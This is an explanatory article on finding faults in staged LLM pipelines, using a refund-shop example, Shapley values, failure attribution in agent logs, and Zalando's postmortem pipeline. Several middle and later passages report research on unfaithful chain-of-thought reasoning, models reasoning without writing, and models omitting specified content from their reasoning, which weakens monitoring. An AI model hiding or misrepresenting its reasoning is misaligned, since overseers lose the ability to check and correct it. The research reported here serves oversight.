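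To see how much each fault contributed, the shop can repair the stages separately. Here a repaired stage does its own job correctly on whatever it receives:

| | Stage 3 adds delivery | Stage 3 repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 misreads the box | $90 | $80 |
| Stage 1 repaired | $76.50 | $68 |

The customer got $22 too much. Repairing stage 1 removes $13.50 of the excess if the shop does it first and $12 if it repairs stage 3 first, an average of $12.75. For stage 3, the average is $9.25. The two averages add up to $22 and are called *Shapley values*, which are used in game theory to divide a joint result among its contributors.

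Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ADOPT*, used Shapley values to improve pipelines for which people had marked only the final answers. Their program tries old and new prompts for the stages in different combinations. For a pipeline with m stages, stage i gets

Σ [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where v(S) is the pipeline's score when the stages in S use their new prompts, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. Stages with larger values then get more new prompts to try. The number of combinations doubles with each stage, so the program estimates the values from combinations it has already run. The refund shop could run all 16.

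These values measure how much a new prompt helped. A stage that causes most of the errors will get a value near zero if its new prompt is no better than the old one, so the method complements the replacement test but can't take its place.

### Asking a model to find the failing step

Replacement is harder with agents that choose their own steps, because there are no fixed stages and a run may be long and expensive to repeat. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, describe finding the decisive error in such a run as subtle work that takes people a lot of effort. They proposed three ways for a model to do it from the log:

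| Method | Calls for a 64-step log | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 1 | Overlooking a detail in a long context |
| Judge one step at a time, stopping at the first mistake | Up to 64 | Stopping early at a correct step |
| Decide which half contains the mistake, then halve again | 6 | Choosing the wrong half |

Small error rates compound over repeated judgments. Suppose the real mistake is at step 20 and a model judging one step at a time wrongly flags 5% of correct steps. If its errors are independent, it reaches step 20 without a false flag only 38% of the time. A model that instead repeatedly chooses which half of the remaining steps contains the mistake, and is right 90% of the time, gets all six choices right in 53% of logs.

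A model can also detect an error but attribute it to the wrong step, as *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* found with checkers. Zhao and colleagues say that methods that have a model reason backwards from the final answer have trouble telling an error in the current step from an earlier one. For the refund shop, a model's guess is probably most useful for deciding which output to replace first.

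### What was passed on and why the model answered

A trace can show that stage 2 received "box: open" and returned clause 4, but not why. The model's written reasoning may not explain this either. Researchers call reasoning *faithful* to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its answer.

The replacement test uses only inputs and outputs, so it works even if the model's stated reasoning is unfaithful. Faithfulness matters when the shop wants to rewrite stage 2's prompt and needs to know what went wrong inside that stage.

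Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether splitting a question makes reasoning more faithful in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023). They gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four sets to a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. The model either wrote an ordinary chain of thought, answered a series of subquestions in one output, or answered each subquestion in a separate call, and a final call combined the answers.

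In one test, the model had to give its answer after each step, with the rest of its reasoning cut off. If it reaches the same answer with most of its reasoning missing, the answer probably didn't depend on that reasoning. In a second test, the model, working in a separate context, added a mistake to one step and then rewrote the steps that followed. In a third, the reasoning was left unaltered, but the question included a user's suggestion of a wrong answer.

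| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one output | Subquestions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting (higher means more dependence) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Separate calls did best on all three tests of faithfulness but lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. Putting the subquestions in one output preserved accuracy but gave mixed results on faithfulness. Compared with a chain of thought, the answers depended more on the written steps when those contained a mistake, but the user's suggestion also swayed them more. None of the reasoning samples that the researchers read mentioned the suggestion.

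This is a good reason to withhold the letter from the stage that calculates the refund. A customer who writes "you owe me $90" can't influence a stage that receives only a clause and a price.

Some of the lost accuracy came from subquestions that made no sense without the original question, the same kind of loss that Bu and colleagues later measured in handoffs. Some of it may be unavoidable, because an answer that depends more on the intermediate results also inherits more of their mistakes.

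An unchanged answer in the planted-mistake test doesn't prove that the model ignored its reasoning, because the model rewrote the later steps and could have corrected the mistake there. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also note that nobody can compare the text with the model's true reasoning, and they tested only one model, which is now very old.

Later researchers have mostly studied the more practical question of whether someone reading the reasoning can predict or catch bad behaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that the leading models it tested could generally, though not perfectly, be monitored this way, and that longer reasoning usually made monitoring easier. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This training made monitoring easier in all three models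 whose reasoning they had deliberately made less revealing. In unaltered models, it made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

### Testing whether a stage uses its handoff

When stage 2 is also given the original letter, it can pick the clause from the letter and ignore stage 1's output. The trace still shows that output going into stage 2, so stage 2's choice appears to be based on it.

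Radhakrishnan and colleagues' separate-call method also re-grounded the last call by giving it the original question along with the subanswers. About two thirds of the answers stayed the same after a planted mistake. Not every planted mistake should change an answer, so the share of answers that did not depend on the subanswers must be smaller than the share that stayed the same.

The shop can test for this by altering the handoff. It takes letters that stage 1 read correctly, changes "open" to "unopened" or the reverse, and leaves the letter itself alone. Suppose it does this with 100 letters:

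| Stage 2 sees | Clause fits the altered handoff | Clause fits the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Handoff only | 95 | 5 |
| Handoff and letter | 30 | 70 |

With re-grounding, stage 2 followed the letter 70 times. For those letters, a stage 1 error about the box wouldn't have caused a wrong refund, and correcting stage 1 wouldn't fix one. The shop should also rerun the letters with the handoff unaltered, to see how often the clause changes by chance. It is also worth testing the reverse, altering the letter and keeping the handoff, because a stage may use both.

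Stage 2 is right to follow the letter when the handoff is wrong, but it leaves no record that it overrode stage 1. The shop can add a field where stage 2 records any conflict between the handoff and the letter, and a gate that stops the run when the field isn't empty. It can then test the field on the 70 overrides. If stage 2 records a conflict in only 20 of them, an empty field is weak evidence that the handoff and the letter agree.

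### Reasoning that nobody can read

A re-grounded stage can bypass its handoff more easily if the model can solve the whole task without writing anything down, and models have become much better at this. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested this ability with mathematics problems. 凤凰网科技 reports that, without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes.

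*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and roughly estimated the time horizon at 15 to 40 minutes, though anything from eight minutes to an hour is possible. The upper end is hard to measure because the model solved nearly all the tasks. A forecast based on data up to April 2026 had predicted that models would pass seven minutes by 2028.

These results come from mathematics and puzzles, but choosing between two refund clauses takes a person a minute or two, so a model of this kind probably doesn't need to write out the steps. The reasoning it does write could then be a tidy account of a decision it had already made.

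Models can also leave things out of their reasoning on purpose. In AISI's tests, recent models were better than older ones at omitting specified content when told to, though they had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

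The trend seems to follow from ordinary progress. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) examines how OpenAI's training choices affect models' ability to reason without writing and to control their written reasoning. Models that predicted text better after their initial training were also better at reasoning without writing, and some changes to the architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

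In a pipeline, this weakens the evidence from reasoning text but not the evidence from replacing outputs or altering handoffs, because those tests work the same way however the model reaches its answer. The same problem is also a reason to keep some stages narrow. A stage that receives only "clause 5, $80" cannot work out the refund from the letter, whether or not it writes out its reasoning.

### Zalando's incident reports

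The online fashion retailer Zalando uses a staged pipeline on its *postmortems*, the reports engineers write after an outage. According to *Dead Ends or Data Goldmines?* (Kolesnikov, 2025), the company wanted to know why its data storage systems kept failing. It had thousands of reports, and each took a person 15 to 20 minutes to read.

The pipeline has five stages. It summarises each report, identifies the storage systems that directly contributed to the outage, and describes each system's role in three to five sentences. It then looks for patterns across all the descriptions and suggests where to invest. Zalando chose this over one call with a very long context because models tended to overlook or distort details in the middle of long inputs.

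People can read the input and output of every stage. During development, Zalando's staff compared all the digests with the original reports and voted each one up or down. They used the votes to improve the prompts and choose a model for each stage. Later they checked only a random 10% to 20% of the summaries in each batch, though people still edit the final report.

Early versions used models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, which invented material in up to 40% of cases at the summary and analysis stages. In one case, a model described an outage of the database DynamoDB that never happened, because the report linked to a guide with "DynamoDB" in its title. Stricter prompts brought the rate below 15%, and it became negligible after a move to a larger model.

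Another fault, which has been harder to remove, is that the models blame a system because a report mentions it prominently, even when it had no part in the outage. Kolesnikov still sees this in about 10% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4, despite prompts that forbid guessing and give examples of what to avoid. This error rate is also some evidence of how well a model can find the cause of a failure from a written account.

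Because the stages are readable, a reviewer who finds a digest wrongly blaming DynamoDB can check whether the claim was already in the summary. A vote on the digest alone wouldn't show where the error began. Kolesnikov also credits the readable stages with winning over sceptical colleagues, and reports that the analysis now takes hours instead of days. The account gives no error rates for individual stages and no measured comparison with a single call to the same model.

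Zalando can estimate how common an error is by checking a sample, but this doesn't remove most of the errors. If 100 of 1,000 summaries name the wrong system as the cause, a sample of 10% to 20% will contain about 10 to 20 of them. Zalando can tolerate the rest because it is looking for patterns across many outages, and one bad digest hardly changes a pattern. At the refund shop, each error the sample misses results in a wrong payment to a customer.
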